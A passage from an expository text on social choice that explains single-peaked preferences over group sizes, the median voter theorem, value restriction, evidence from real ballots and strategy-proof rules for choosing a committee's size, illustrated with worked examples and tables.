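Neither row in the table is concave. If quiet were worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 instead, and savings 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, the sizes would still rank in the same order on each. But the sum would be 10, 13, 14, 13 and 10, with a peak at 3. So we can't tell from the two rankings alone whether the tenant likes a household of three best or least. That depends on how quickly the quiet disappears and the savings grow.

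A tenant who cares only about the worse of the two concerns would have different preferences. The lower of the two original payoffs at each size is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so size three is best. Taking the lower payoff never creates a valley, because the sizes at which both payoffs reach a given level are the overlap of two intervals, which is itself an interval. But taking the lower payoff can create a tie between the two best sizes.

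### Rounding a continuous optimum

It is often convenient to treat group size as continuous, find the best value x*, and then look for the best whole number. If the payoff rises up to x* and falls after it, the best whole number is one of the two on either side of x*, though not necessarily the nearer one.

Suppose a bench has room for 4.6 people. Each person adds 1 to the payoff up to that point, and beyond it crowding reduces the payoff by 5 per person. The continuous optimum is 4.6, which rounds to 5. The payoff is 4 with four people and 4.6 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 with five, so four is better. Finding the best whole number therefore requires comparing the payoffs at the whole numbers on either side of the continuous optimum.

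Rounding does work when the payoff is symmetric around x*, as it is for the buyer who orders whole units. At a cost of 2.5, the continuous optimum is 47.5 and the orders of 47 and 48 tie, although any quantity between them would be better if the buyer could order it. A continuous payoff with a single peak can therefore have a two-point plateau over whole numbers. If the continuous payoff has several humps, comparing the whole numbers on either side of x* is not enough, because the highest hump may be a narrow spike between them and the best whole number may be elsewhere.

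### Naturally and generally single-peaked sizes

So far we have assumed that sizes are in numerical order. Preferences that are single-peaked in this order are called naturally single-peaked. As far as Brandt and colleagues know, most papers on hedonic games consider only this kind, because sizes are already numbers. They added generally single-peaked preferences, which need only be single-peaked in some order shared by all agents. This is in the spirit of Black, whose options had no built-in order. Fioravanti and colleagues also allow any reordering of the sizes and treat the natural order as a special case.

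A preference for even sizes shows how the two can differ. In a chess club, players pair off, so one person sits out each round when the group has an odd number of members. All the members prefer any even size to any odd one. Among odd sizes they prefer larger ones, since each person then sits out less often. They disagree about which even size is best.

| | Eva | Finn | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 4 | 6 |
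| Second | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three rankings is naturally single-peaked, because each places both 2 and 4 above 3. But all three are single-peaked on the axis 2-4-6-5-3-1, so the profile is generally single-peaked.

A shared taste for even sizes isn't always enough for this. Suppose Hana joins with the ranking 4-2-6-1-3-5. She also prefers even sizes, but if she can't play, she would rather be at home than wait in a crowd. She and Eva rank 1, 3 and 5 in opposite orders, and both prefer 4 to 3. Ballester and Haeringer showed that no common axis is compatible with this two-agent pattern. If the club allows only even sizes, all four members have naturally single-peaked preferences over 2, 4 and 6.

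On an axis such as 2-4-6-5-3-1, the payoff change from each size to the next no longer measures the effect of one more member, though its sign can still be checked. The step from 2 to 4 adds two people, and the step from 6 to 5 removes one. Arguments that add members one at a time may therefore fail for generally single-peaked preferences. Even a small departure from the numerical order can matter. Brandt and colleagues give a seven-agent game on the axis 1-2-3-5-4-6-7, which swaps only 4 and 5, where one of their stability results for the natural order fails.

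## When majority voting works under single-peaked preferences

The reading group could not settle on a size because its majority votes over 2, 4 and 6 formed a cycle. This cannot happen when an odd number of voters have strict single-peaked preferences on a common axis. Black proved that the middle voter's favourite option then beats every other option in a two-way vote, a result economists call the median voter theorem.

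### The median voter theorem

Suppose n voters, where n is odd, have strict single-peaked preferences on one axis. List their peaks from left to right, repeating any peak that several voters share. The median peak is the one in the middle of the list, at position (n + 1)/2. Call it c. The proof that c is the Condorcet winner goes as follows:

1. Take any option a to the left of c. The voters at positions (n + 1)/2 to n all have peaks at c or further right, and they are a majority.
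2. For each of these voters, c is either the peak itself or lies between the peak and a. Either way, the voter prefers c to a, so c beats a.
3. If a is to the right of c, the same argument works with the voters at positions 1 to (n + 1)/2.

For example, suppose five members of a club are deciding whether its committee should have 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seats. Their rankings are single-peaked on the numerical order.

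| | Ida | Jon | Kim | Leo | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Worst | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median peak is Kim's, at 5. Kim, Leo and Mia prefer 5 to 4, and everyone but Ida prefers 5 to 3. Ida, Jon and Kim prefer 5 to 6, and everyone but Mia prefers 5 to 7. So 5 wins every vote once it has entered, and the order of the votes no longer matters, unlike in the reading group, where the size that entered last always won.

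The peaks alone determine the winner. If the club allowed larger committees and Mia's favourite size were 20, the winner would still be 5. The strength of people's preferences makes no difference either. If two voters slightly prefer a committee of three to a committee of four, and a third voter strongly prefers four, the majority still chooses three.

The median depends on the axis, which need not be the numerical order. On the chess club's axis, 2-4-6-5-3-1, three members with peaks at 1, 2 and 5 would choose 5, not the numerical median of 2, because 5 lies between the other two peaks on that axis.

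### Even numbers of voters

When the number of voters n is even, there are two middle peaks, at positions n/2 and n/2 + 1. The weak Condorcet winners are these two peaks and every option between them.

To see why, let c be any option in this stretch. Half of the voters have peaks at c or further right, so they prefer c to everything on its left. The other half have peaks at c or further left, so they prefer c to everything on its right. So c gets at least half of the votes in every comparison. An option to the left of both middle peaks loses to the left middle peak, because n/2 + 1 voters have peaks at that point or further right. Similarly, an option to the right of both loses to the right middle peak. If the two middle peaks coincide, the option at that point beats all the others.

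If Kim misses the club's meeting, the remaining peaks are 3, 4, 6 and 7. Sizes 4, 5 and 6 are then all weak Condorcet winners. Size 5 is nobody's favourite, but it ties with 4 and 6 and beats 3 and 7.

The club can avoid such ties by giving the chair a casting vote, which has the same effect as counting the chair twice. If Jon is the chair, the peaks become 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7, and size 4 wins.

### From a winner to a ranking

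With an odd number of voters, the majority relation is transitive, so majority voting ranks all the options. To prove this, we put the Condorcet winner first and remove it from everyone's ranking. The remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the median of the new peaks is the next option, and we repeat this until no options are left. Each option beats every option removed after it, so the majority relation is the order of removal.

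The club's five members produce the following rounds.

| Sizes left | Ida | Jon | Kim | Leo | Mia | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3, 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The majority ranking is therefore 5-6-4-7-3, which none of the five members holds. Kim and Leo come closest. Kim's ranking differs only in placing 7 above 4, and Leo's differs only in placing 6 above 5. Elkind and colleagues explain that this can happen because different voters can be the median at different stages. Kim is the median voter in the first round but not in the third. In a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, however, some voter's ranking always matches the majority ranking.

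The majority ranking is nevertheless single-peaked on the same axis, with its peak at the median peak c. Suppose a lies to the right of c, and b lies between them. A majority of voters have peaks at c or to its left, so b lies between each of their peaks and a. They all prefer b to a, so b beats a. The same argument works for options on the left. If the club's rules forbid a committee of five, the majority's next choice is therefore a neighbouring size, here six.

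With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority relation intransitive. The following example adapts one with four voters from Elkind and colleagues, using committee sizes as the options.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Sizes 4 and 5 tie, and so do 5 and 3. If the group treated tied sizes as interchangeable, it could move from 4 to 5 and then from 5 to 3, even though all four voters prefer 4 to 3.

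Wins remain transitive even when ties are not. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. With single-peaked preferences, no voter ranks the middle one of three options last, so we can check each position on the axis:

- If y is in the middle, everyone who prefers x to y must also prefer y to z. The majority for x over y therefore prefers x to z.
- If x is in the middle, everyone who prefers y to z must also prefer x to z, so x beats z.
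- z cannot be in the middle. The majority for x over y and the majority for y over z share at least one voter, and that voter would rank z last.

### What the theorem assumes

The median result requires all voters to have single-peaked preferences on a common axis, and a single exception can be enough to cause a cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, give a pattern that produces such a cycle with any odd number of voters from three up. With 101 voters, suppose 50 rank three sizes 2-4-6, 50 rank them 4-6-2, and one ranks them 6-2-4. Then 2 beats 4 by 51 to 50, 4 beats 6 by 100 to 1, and 6 beats 2 by 51 to 50. These majorities form a cycle even though all but one of the voters have single-peaked preferences on the numerical order.

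Strict preferences also matter, because under the weak definition, which allows flat stretches anywhere, a cycle can occur even when everyone's preferences fit the axis. Suppose nine people are choosing between 3, 5 and 7 seats. Four like 3 best and are indifferent between 5 and 7. Three rank 5 first, then 7, then 3. Two like 7 best and are indifferent between 3 and 5. If people abstain when they are indifferent, 3 beats 5 by four to three, 5 beats 7 by three to two, and 7 beats 3 by five to four. This is a problem for coalition sizes because papers on coalitions generally use the weak definition.

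The theorem also assumes that everyone votes, and votes sincerely. If Leo and Mia stay home, the median of the remaining three peaks is 4 instead of 5. If voters misstate their rankings but the stated rankings are still single-peaked, the winner is the median of the stated peaks, which may differ from the median of the true peaks.

Finally, the voters must compare options two at a time. In plurality voting, where each person names one option and the most popular one wins, the median can lose. Suppose nine voters have these rankings:

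| | Four voters | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Middle | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Worst | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The median peak is 5, which beats 3 by five votes to four and 7 by six to three. Plurality voting picks 3, which loses to both other sizes in two-way votes. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, removes 5 first, and 7 then beats 3 by five votes to four.

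The same thing happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont (Todd and Volić, *BallotRank*, 2026). Kurt Wright would have won under plurality voting and Bob Kiss won under instant runoff, but Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes of the three candidates, so he was eliminated first. Such cases seem to be uncommon. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of the 419 elections that had one.

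### Choices with two dimensions

The median result also fails when options differ in more than one way. Suppose three members must choose the committee's size and its number of monthly meetings together. There are three proposals:

- Plan A has 3 seats and 1 meeting.
- Plan B has 4 seats and 4 meetings.
- Plan C has 6 seats and 2 meetings.

Each plan is one member's ideal. The member who likes A best compares the other plans by size first. B's 4 seats are closer to A's 3 than C's 6 are, so this member ranks the plans A-B-C. The other two members compare the number of meetings first. The member who likes B best ranks them B-C-A, because C's two meetings are closer to B's four than A's one is. The member who likes C best ranks them C-A-B, because A's one meeting is closer to C's two than B's four are.

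Each member has one ideal size and one ideal number of meetings, and prefers any plan that is closer to both. Yet in majority votes, plan A beats plan B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Taking the median on each question separately gives 4 seats and 2 meetings. This plan beats all three proposals, but it loses to a different plan with 3 seats and 3 meetings. The first member prefers that plan for its size, and the second prefers it for its number of meetings. The separate medians therefore don't guarantee a Condorcet winner among all possible plans.

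People seem to have preferences of this kind over several dimensions. In the survey in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants chose between pairs of budgets, one nearer to their ideal than the other. With three budget topics, 66 of 87 people chose the nearer budget every time, as did 13 of 30 with four topics and 16 of 33 with five. Even with five topics, people chose the nearer budget in about 90% of comparisons. But such consistency does not rule out majority cycles, as the example of the three committee members shows.

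### Value restriction

Single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles. In 1966 Amartya Sen proposed a wider condition called value restriction. A set of rankings satisfies it if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle option last, and single-dipped preferences do because nobody ranks the middle option first.

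Value restriction prevents majority cycles. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter has the ranking x-y-z, another has y-z-x and a third has z-x-y. Each option comes first in one of these rankings, second in another and last in the third, which value restriction forbids. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, any failure of transitivity includes a cycle of three options, so ruling out these cycles makes the majority relation transitive.

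The converse also holds if we want a guarantee for every odd number of voters with rankings from the set. The six possible rankings of three options form two cycles: x-y-z, y-z-x, z-x-y and their reverses. For the guarantee to hold, the set must lack at least one ranking from each cycle. Feld and Grofman go through the cases. Suppose x-y-z is missing from the first cycle. If y-x-z is missing from the second, nobody ranks z last. If x-z-y is missing instead, nobody ranks x first, and if z-y-x is missing, nobody ranks y second.

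The chess club with Hana shows the difference between the two conditions. Its four rankings have no common axis, but they satisfy value restriction:

- Among 1, 3 and 5, nobody ranks 3 first.
- Among 2, 4 and 6, nobody ranks 4 last.
- Among two even sizes and one odd size, nobody ranks the odd one first.
- Among one even size and two odd sizes, nobody ranks the even one second.

Any odd number of members with these rankings would therefore have a transitive majority relation.

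### Puppe's characterisation

Since many sets of rankings guarantee transitive majorities, one might ask why single-peaked preferences get so much attention. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a set of strict rankings guarantees transitive majorities for every odd number of voters, and also satisfies three conditions:

- Every option is the favourite in at least one ranking.
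- Two of the rankings are exact opposites.
- One can get from any ranking in the set to any other by swapping two neighbouring options at a time, without leaving the set.

Puppe proves that all the rankings in the set must then be single-peaked on a common axis, which can be either of the two opposite rankings. The third condition can be weakened to require only one such path between the two opposite rankings. Conversely, the set of all single-peaked rankings on a given axis has all these properties.

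The conditions are plausible for group sizes. Any size might be somebody's favourite, and one person may want the group as small as possible while another wants it as large as possible. The third condition is the most restrictive, because it excludes societies split into camps with nobody in between. Suppose some club members prefer committees of 3 or 4 to committees of 8 or 9, the others prefer the reverse, and members may rank the sizes within each pair either way. Among any three of these sizes, one is never in second place, as with 3, 4 and 8, where 8 always comes first or last. Majorities are therefore transitive, but all four sizes are somebody's last choice, so no axis fits. Nobody has a mixed ranking such as 3-8-4-9, which would be needed to get from one camp to the other by single swaps.

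Without the first condition, a set can be larger than any single-peaked set. The largest sets that guarantee transitive majorities over four, five and six options contain 9, 20 and 45 rankings, compared with 8, 16 and 32 single-peaked rankings on one axis. Some sets of these sizes satisfy Puppe's second and third conditions. By his theorem, each of them must have at least one option that no ranking places first.

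Puppe calls his result a conditional defence of single-peakedness. The result matters to someone who wants a guarantee for every electorate drawn from a set of rankings, which he acknowledges is a lot to ask. An actual group only needs its own majority relation to be transitive.

### Evidence from ballots

Exactly single-peaked profiles are rare in real data. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 "elections", mostly from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. From each of their main data sets, they drew 500 samples of 30 rankings over 15 candidates. Only 1.3% of the samples were single-peaked on any axis, and all but two of these came from weekly boxing rankings, which are very similar to one another. Only about 56% of the samples could be made single-peaked by removing up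 to ten of the 15 candidates.

There is little reason to expect a common axis for songs or racing drivers, so this is weak evidence about group sizes. But studies of people's own opinions also find that single-peaked preferences are rare. Boehmer and Schaar cite Mattei's study of Netflix film ratings, in which only 0.03% of elections with three or four candidates were single-peaked.

Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, examined two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes. In both, they would have had to remove over 95% of the voters to make the rest single-peaked. The remaining few per cent are still more than we would expect by chance, since a given axis fits only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine candidates, or 0.07%. Sui and colleagues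 found that the ballots were nearly single-peaked in two dimensions, but as with the committee plans, being single-peaked in two dimensions doesn't prevent cycles.

Nevertheless, most elections have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić counted them in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
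| Australian states and cities | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The online polls that had a winner averaged only 33 voters and nine options. Ties are more likely in small groups, so some of the polls without a winner may have had ties rather than cycles. A club choosing its committee is closer in size to these polls than to a public election, so the figures for public elections may be too high for a club.

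Both exceptions in the United States were cycles. In the 2021 council election in Minneapolis's Ward 2, with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The other was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, where the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes, so changing a few dozen votes would have broken either cycle.

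### Partly single-peaked electorates

Cycles may be rare because voters who don't fit the axis often cancel each other out. Niemi (1969), in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, studied electorates in which only some voters share an axis. With three voters, three options and all rankings equally likely, the probability of a cycle is only 25% even when no axis fits all three voters.

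Niemi also simulated larger electorates with three options. A transitive majority relation became more likely as the share of single-peaked rankings rose and, for a fixed share, as the number of voters grew. Once more than two thirds of the voters shared an axis, it was almost certain in large electorates.

Feld and Grofman explain this by cancelling opposite rankings. A voter who ranks three options x-y-z and one who ranks them z-y-x disagree about every pair, so removing both voters leaves every pairwise majority margin unchanged. After all such removals, the majority relation over the three options is transitive if the remaining rankings are single-peaked on some axis, or if more than half of them are identical.

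For example, the reading group's three members rank the sizes 2-4-6, 4-6-2 and 6-2-4, which produces a cycle. Suppose two newcomers both rank them 6-4-2. One of them cancels the voter with 2-4-6, leaving 4-6-2, 6-2-4 and 6-4-2. None of these three voters ranks 6 last, so their rankings are single-peaked on the axis 4-6-2. The majority ranking of all five people is 6-4-2, even though the three original members still form a cycle among themselves.

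If the voters outside the common axis have random rankings, those rankings mostly cancel out in a large electorate. Feld and Grofman conclude that even a small group with a shared axis can then determine the majority ranking. This depends heavily on the randomness, because the rankings of several groups that each have their own axis may not cancel out. The example with 101 voters also shows that one person can cause a cycle when the rest are evenly split. The share of voters who fit an axis is therefore a useful indicator of whether majority voting will avoid a cycle, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

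### Can discussion create a common axis?

People who disagree about what to do may still come to agree on what the disagreement is about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again.

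For each issue, List and colleagues found the axis that fitted the most participants and measured the share who fitted it. This share rose by 10 percentage points on average but varied a good deal between issues, as these five show.

| Issue | Participants | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 132 | 4 | 51.5% | 80.3% |
| Goals of a Texas electricity company | 230 | 5 | 24.3% | 33.0% |
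| Airport service, New Haven | 132 | 3 | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Australia's head of state | 343 | 3 | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| Britain's monarchy | 258 | 3 | 65.1% | 64.7% |

The percentages are hard to compare when the number of options differs. With three options and no ties, some axis always fits at least two thirds of the voters, while with five options the minimum is 13%. The British figures are therefore about as low as they can be, and the Texas figures are well above their minimum.

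On average, the share rose by 13 points for the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and fell slightly for the three prominent ones (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy). List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed the prominent issues at length. The largest increase was for revenue sharing, where the options have a fairly obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Group sizes also have an obvious order, though none of the polls asked about them.

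On nine of the thirteen issues, participants' first choices became more divided, so growing agreement on the best option can't fully explain the increase. Learning may have played a part. On the ten issues for which List and colleagues could measure factual knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the others. But participants weren't randomly assigned to learn more, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

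The order of discussion gives better evidence that the discussion itself mattered. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the increase for revenue sharing came in the period when they discussed it.

All thirteen issues in these polls had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, even when fewer than a quarter of the participants fitted any one axis. The polls therefore can't show whether discussion removes majority cycles that prevent a winner.

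## Choosing the size of one group by reports or votes

The median voter theorem identifies the majority's choice only if people state their preferences honestly. If the group chooses the median of the reported peaks, no one with single-peaked preferences can gain by misreporting them, whatever the others report. A rule with this property is called strategy-proof.

### Why the median works and the average does not

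Suppose five people each name the number of seats they want on a committee, and their peaks are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 8. The median is 3. The person who wants 6 seats would like to raise the median, but it stays at 3 whether this person answers 6, 8 or 100. The person who wants 2 seats can change the outcome, but only for the worse, such as by answering 8, which raises the median to 6.

The average of the five peaks is 4.4, and it is easy to manipulate. The fourth person can raise it to 6 by answering 14 instead of 6. People who want a small committee have less room to exaggerate, because they can't ask for fewer than one seat.

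Even voters who coordinate their answers cannot move the median in a way that benefits them all. To raise it above 3, at least one person whose peak is 3 or lower must report a number above 3. The size then moves up, away from that person's peak, and leaves them worse off. The same argument applies to lowering the median.

Few voting rules have this property. As Elkind and colleagues put it, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can manipulate every non-trivial rule when there are at least three options. Dictatorships are an example of a trivial rule. The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking, so it does not apply to the median when voters are single-peaked, because they can then have only some rankings.

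### Fixed extra votes

In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied rules that treat all n voters alike and use only their reported peaks. He showed that such a rule is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if it picks the median of the n reports and n + 1 extra votes. The extra votes, known as phantom voters, are part of the rule and do not depend on the reports.

An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Many of these rules can choose inefficient outcomes. With six extra votes at 5, for example, the outcome is 5 even if all five people want 3. If the rule must always be efficient, Moulin's theorem holds with n − 1 extra votes instead of n + 1. The real voters then outnumber the extra votes, so the outcome always lies between the lowest and highest peaks.

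For the committee, this means four extra votes. If all four are at 5, the nine votes in order are 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the outcome is 5 instead of 3. Size 5 is then the default, and the outcome differs from it only if all five people want a larger committee or all five want a smaller one. Placing the extra votes at other sizes gives other rules, as the following table shows for committees of 1 to 10 seats.

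| Four extra votes | Outcome for 2, 3, 3, 6, 8 | What the rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10, 10 | 3 | the median report |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5, unless all reports are on one side of it |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | the smallest report |
| 1, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | the second-largest report |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | the largest report |

All these rules are strategy-proof for the same reason as the median, since an extra vote is like a voter whose report never changes. The case of a single voter suggests why there are no others. A strategy-proof rule in effect offers this voter a menu of sizes and picks the one they like best. If the menu contained 3 and 5 but not 4, a voter with peak 4 might prefer either, so the rule would need more information than the peak. A rule that uses only the peak must therefore offer a menu without gaps, say all sizes from 3 to 7. It picks the size on the menu closest to the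 peak, which is the median of the peak and two fixed votes at 3 and 7.

With more voters, a rule's extra votes are the sizes it picks when some people report the largest possible size and all the others report the smallest. There are n + 1 extra votes, one for each number of people, from 0 to n, who could report the largest size.

Oil companies have used a similar rule with weighted votes. From 1954, the consortium that produced Iran's oil set its annual output by a vote in which each company's weight was its fixed share of the output. The consortium chose the highest level for which companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more.

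### Whether preferences must be single-peaked

A valley in one person's preferences can make the median manipulable. Suppose three people have peaks at 2, 5 and 7, and the third prefers 3 to 5. The median is 5, but the third person can lower it to 3 by reporting a peak of 3.

Some researchers therefore assume that a well-behaved strategy-proof rule exists and ask what this implies about preferences. Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025), in *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness*, summarise one such result, which Chatterji and Massó published in 2018. It concerns rules that use only people's top choices, treat everyone alike and follow a unanimous first choice. If such a rule is strategy-proof for a sufficiently varied set of preferences, those preferences must satisfy a weakened form of single-peakedness.

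The weakened form is easiest to see with two people and one extra vote at 5. Someone with a peak of 2 must prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to every larger size. This person may rank the sizes above 5 in any order, and may place size 1 anywhere after 2. The ranking 2-3-4-5-7-1-6 is therefore allowed, although it has a valley at 6. The valley gives no reason to misreport, because an honest report of 2 never leads to an outcome above 5. If the other person reports 7, the possible outcomes are 5, 6 and 7, and an honest report gives 5, the best of them.

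Chatterji and colleagues find the same kind of restriction in a different problem, where a group divides fixed amounts of several goods and each person is entitled to a share. They see this as evidence that some form of single-peakedness underlies the positive results in both fields. Both theorems assume rules that use only top choices, so they leave open whether a rule that collects more information could work with quite different preferences.

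### When the rule also chooses the members

The median rule suits a committee because people can care about its size whether or not they sit on it. The rule can reward misreporting if the size also determines who gets in. Suppose five people queue for a boat trip, and the number who sail is the median of their reported ideal sizes. Their ideal sizes, in queue order, are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 3, so the median is 3 and the first three people sail. If the fourth person reports 4 instead of 2, the median rises to 4 and they get a place. They would like a smaller group, but they prefer sailing in a group of four to missing the trip.

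Jackson and Nicolò study rules that place a single facility on a line from 0 to 1 and also choose its users. They make the following assumptions about preferences:

- Each agent has single-peaked preferences over locations, with the same favourite location whatever the number of users.
- At any given location, users have size preferences.
- Agents who are left out don't care where the facility is or who uses it.
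- Each agent prefers at least one possible outcome to being left out, but may prefer being left out to others.

In the basic version, these size preferences are single-peaked and all agents have the same ideal size, k. If only congestion matters, k is 1. If agents mainly want to share costs, k is n, the total number of agents. The rule takes k as given, but it must rely on reports for where agents want the facility, how they trade distance against crowding, and when they would rather stay out.

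The rule must be strategy-proof, efficient and outsider independent. Outsider independence means that if someone who is left out changes their report and is still left out, the outcome stays the same. Jackson and Nicolò prove that every rule with these three properties always admits exactly k users. Such a rule also uses only the reported favourite locations to choose where to put the facility, and always puts it at the favourite location of at least one user.

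So the group's size cannot depend on what people want. For example, suppose everyone likes large groups, two thirds of the agents live at 0 and one third at 1, and nobody wants to use a facility more than a quarter of the line from home. Placing the facility at 0 and letting the people at 1 stay out would be efficient, but a rule with the three properties always makes everyone a user, including those who would rather stay away.

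### Why the size cannot vary

Letting people opt out gives them a reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Suppose Nora and Omar want to share the cost of a workshop on a road that runs from 0 to 1. Nora lives at 0 and would join at any location, because sharing the cost matters more to her than distance. Omar lives at 1 and would join only if the workshop were at 2/3 or beyond. If Nora chooses the location and Omar then decides whether to join, she picks 2/3. But if Omar convinces her that he would join only at 3/4 or beyond, she picks 3/4, which he prefers because it is closer to his home.

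In outline, the general proof extends this idea. Suppose a rule sometimes admits more than k users, and one of them claims to be unwilling to go to the chosen location. If the rule moves the facility to keep this user, people with mild objections can gain by claiming strong ones. If it drops the user instead, the group shrinks towards k. The remaining users prefer the smaller group, so one of them can gain by making a false report that produces it. A longer argument of the same kind rules out groups smaller than k.

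Jackson and Nicolò's result depends on people caring how many others use the facility. They compare it with a model by David Cantala in which people can opt out but don't care about the number of other users. Strategy-proof rules in that model can let the group vary.

The rule is efficient even though it forces some people to take part, because at least one user has both their favourite location and their ideal number of companions, and changing either would hurt that user. But the rule must admit willing people first, since replacing a reluctant user with a willing outsider would be an improvement.

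The range of rules that remain possible depends on k. When k equals n, everyone is a user and the median of the favourite locations is a possible rule, but many of Moulin's other rules are not. For example, with two agents at 0 and 1 and an extra vote at 1/2, the facility goes at 1/2, which is inefficient if both agents would rather stay out than travel that far. Extra votes therefore avoid this problem only at the ends of the line, where they always leave the facility at some agent's favourite location.

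When k is between 1 and n, the rule also needs a way to pick the users, such as a priority list. When k is 1, it must always give the facility to the same agent, who decides where it goes. This result requires outsider independence, because without it a third agent's report could determine whether the first or the second agent gets the facility. When k is n, Jackson and Nicolò don't know whether outsider independence is needed.

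One might instead require free entry and exit, so that no user would rather leave and no outsider would rather join. If k is less than n, no strategy-proof rule can achieve this, even without efficiency or outsider independence. To see why, suppose five people would all enjoy a sauna with up to three users but would rather stay out than be one of four:

1. Free entry and exit leads to exactly three users. With fewer, an outsider would join, and with more, somebody would leave.
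2. One of the two people left out falsely claims to be happy in a group of four.
3. If the rule still left this person out, its outcome would violate free entry according to the reports, because this person would want to join. A group of four would not work either, because the others would leave.
4. The rule must therefore choose a group of three that includes the liar, who gains.

When everyone prefers larger groups, free entry and exit is possible, but under outsider independence a strategy-proof rule must then fix the location in advance and let only the group vary. Jackson and Nicolò conclude that a strategy-proof and efficient rule needs an authority that can force some people to take part or keep others out.

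### When ideal sizes differ

If people disagree about the ideal size and can enter and leave freely, there may be no stable arrangement. Suppose one person would use a facility only alone and another would use it only in company. If the first is there alone, the second joins, so the first leaves. The second, now alone, leaves too, and the first comes back.

Jackson and Nicolò prove that when each agent's ideal group size can be either of two sizes, even two as close as 4 and 5, the only strategy-proof, efficient and outsider-independent rules are dictatorships. The same agent is always a user and always gets their favourite location and ideal group size, though the rule has some freedom in choosing the other users.

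The proof shows that at every profile, some user must get both their favourite location and their ideal size. Otherwise, one could change the agents' reports until every user would rather stay out, and the rule would still choose the same location and group size, which would be inefficient. The agent whose favourite location is chosen may therefore also determine the size, which gives agents a reason to lie about location.

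Suppose Ali, Bea and Cal have favourite locations 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The rule places the facility at the median reported location, and the person who reported it is a user and sets the group's size. Bea wants two users, and the others want three. The facility goes at 0.5, Bea's location, with two users. Now suppose Bea's favourite location is really 0.1. If she reports 0.1, the median is Ali's 0.2 and the group has three users. If she cares more about size than about location, she does better by reporting 0.5. Only letting the same person decide every time removes this incentive to misreport.

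The problem may be milder in practice. Jackson and Nicolò suggest that fixing a size in advance may be close to efficient in a large population whose distribution of ideal sizes is known. With the size fixed, non-dictatorial rules for choosing the location are available again. A designer who can make payments might instead try to change people's ideal sizes.

### When newcomers get a vote

Many clubs choose their size by a vote of the current members, so admitting people also changes who votes next time. Suppose seven people can join a club in a fixed order, and the club can have 3, 5 or 7 members. Their peaks, in order of joining, are 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7. If members think only about the next size, the votes go as follows.

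| Current size | Members' peaks | Median peak | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | grow to 5 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | grow to 7 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | stay at 7 |

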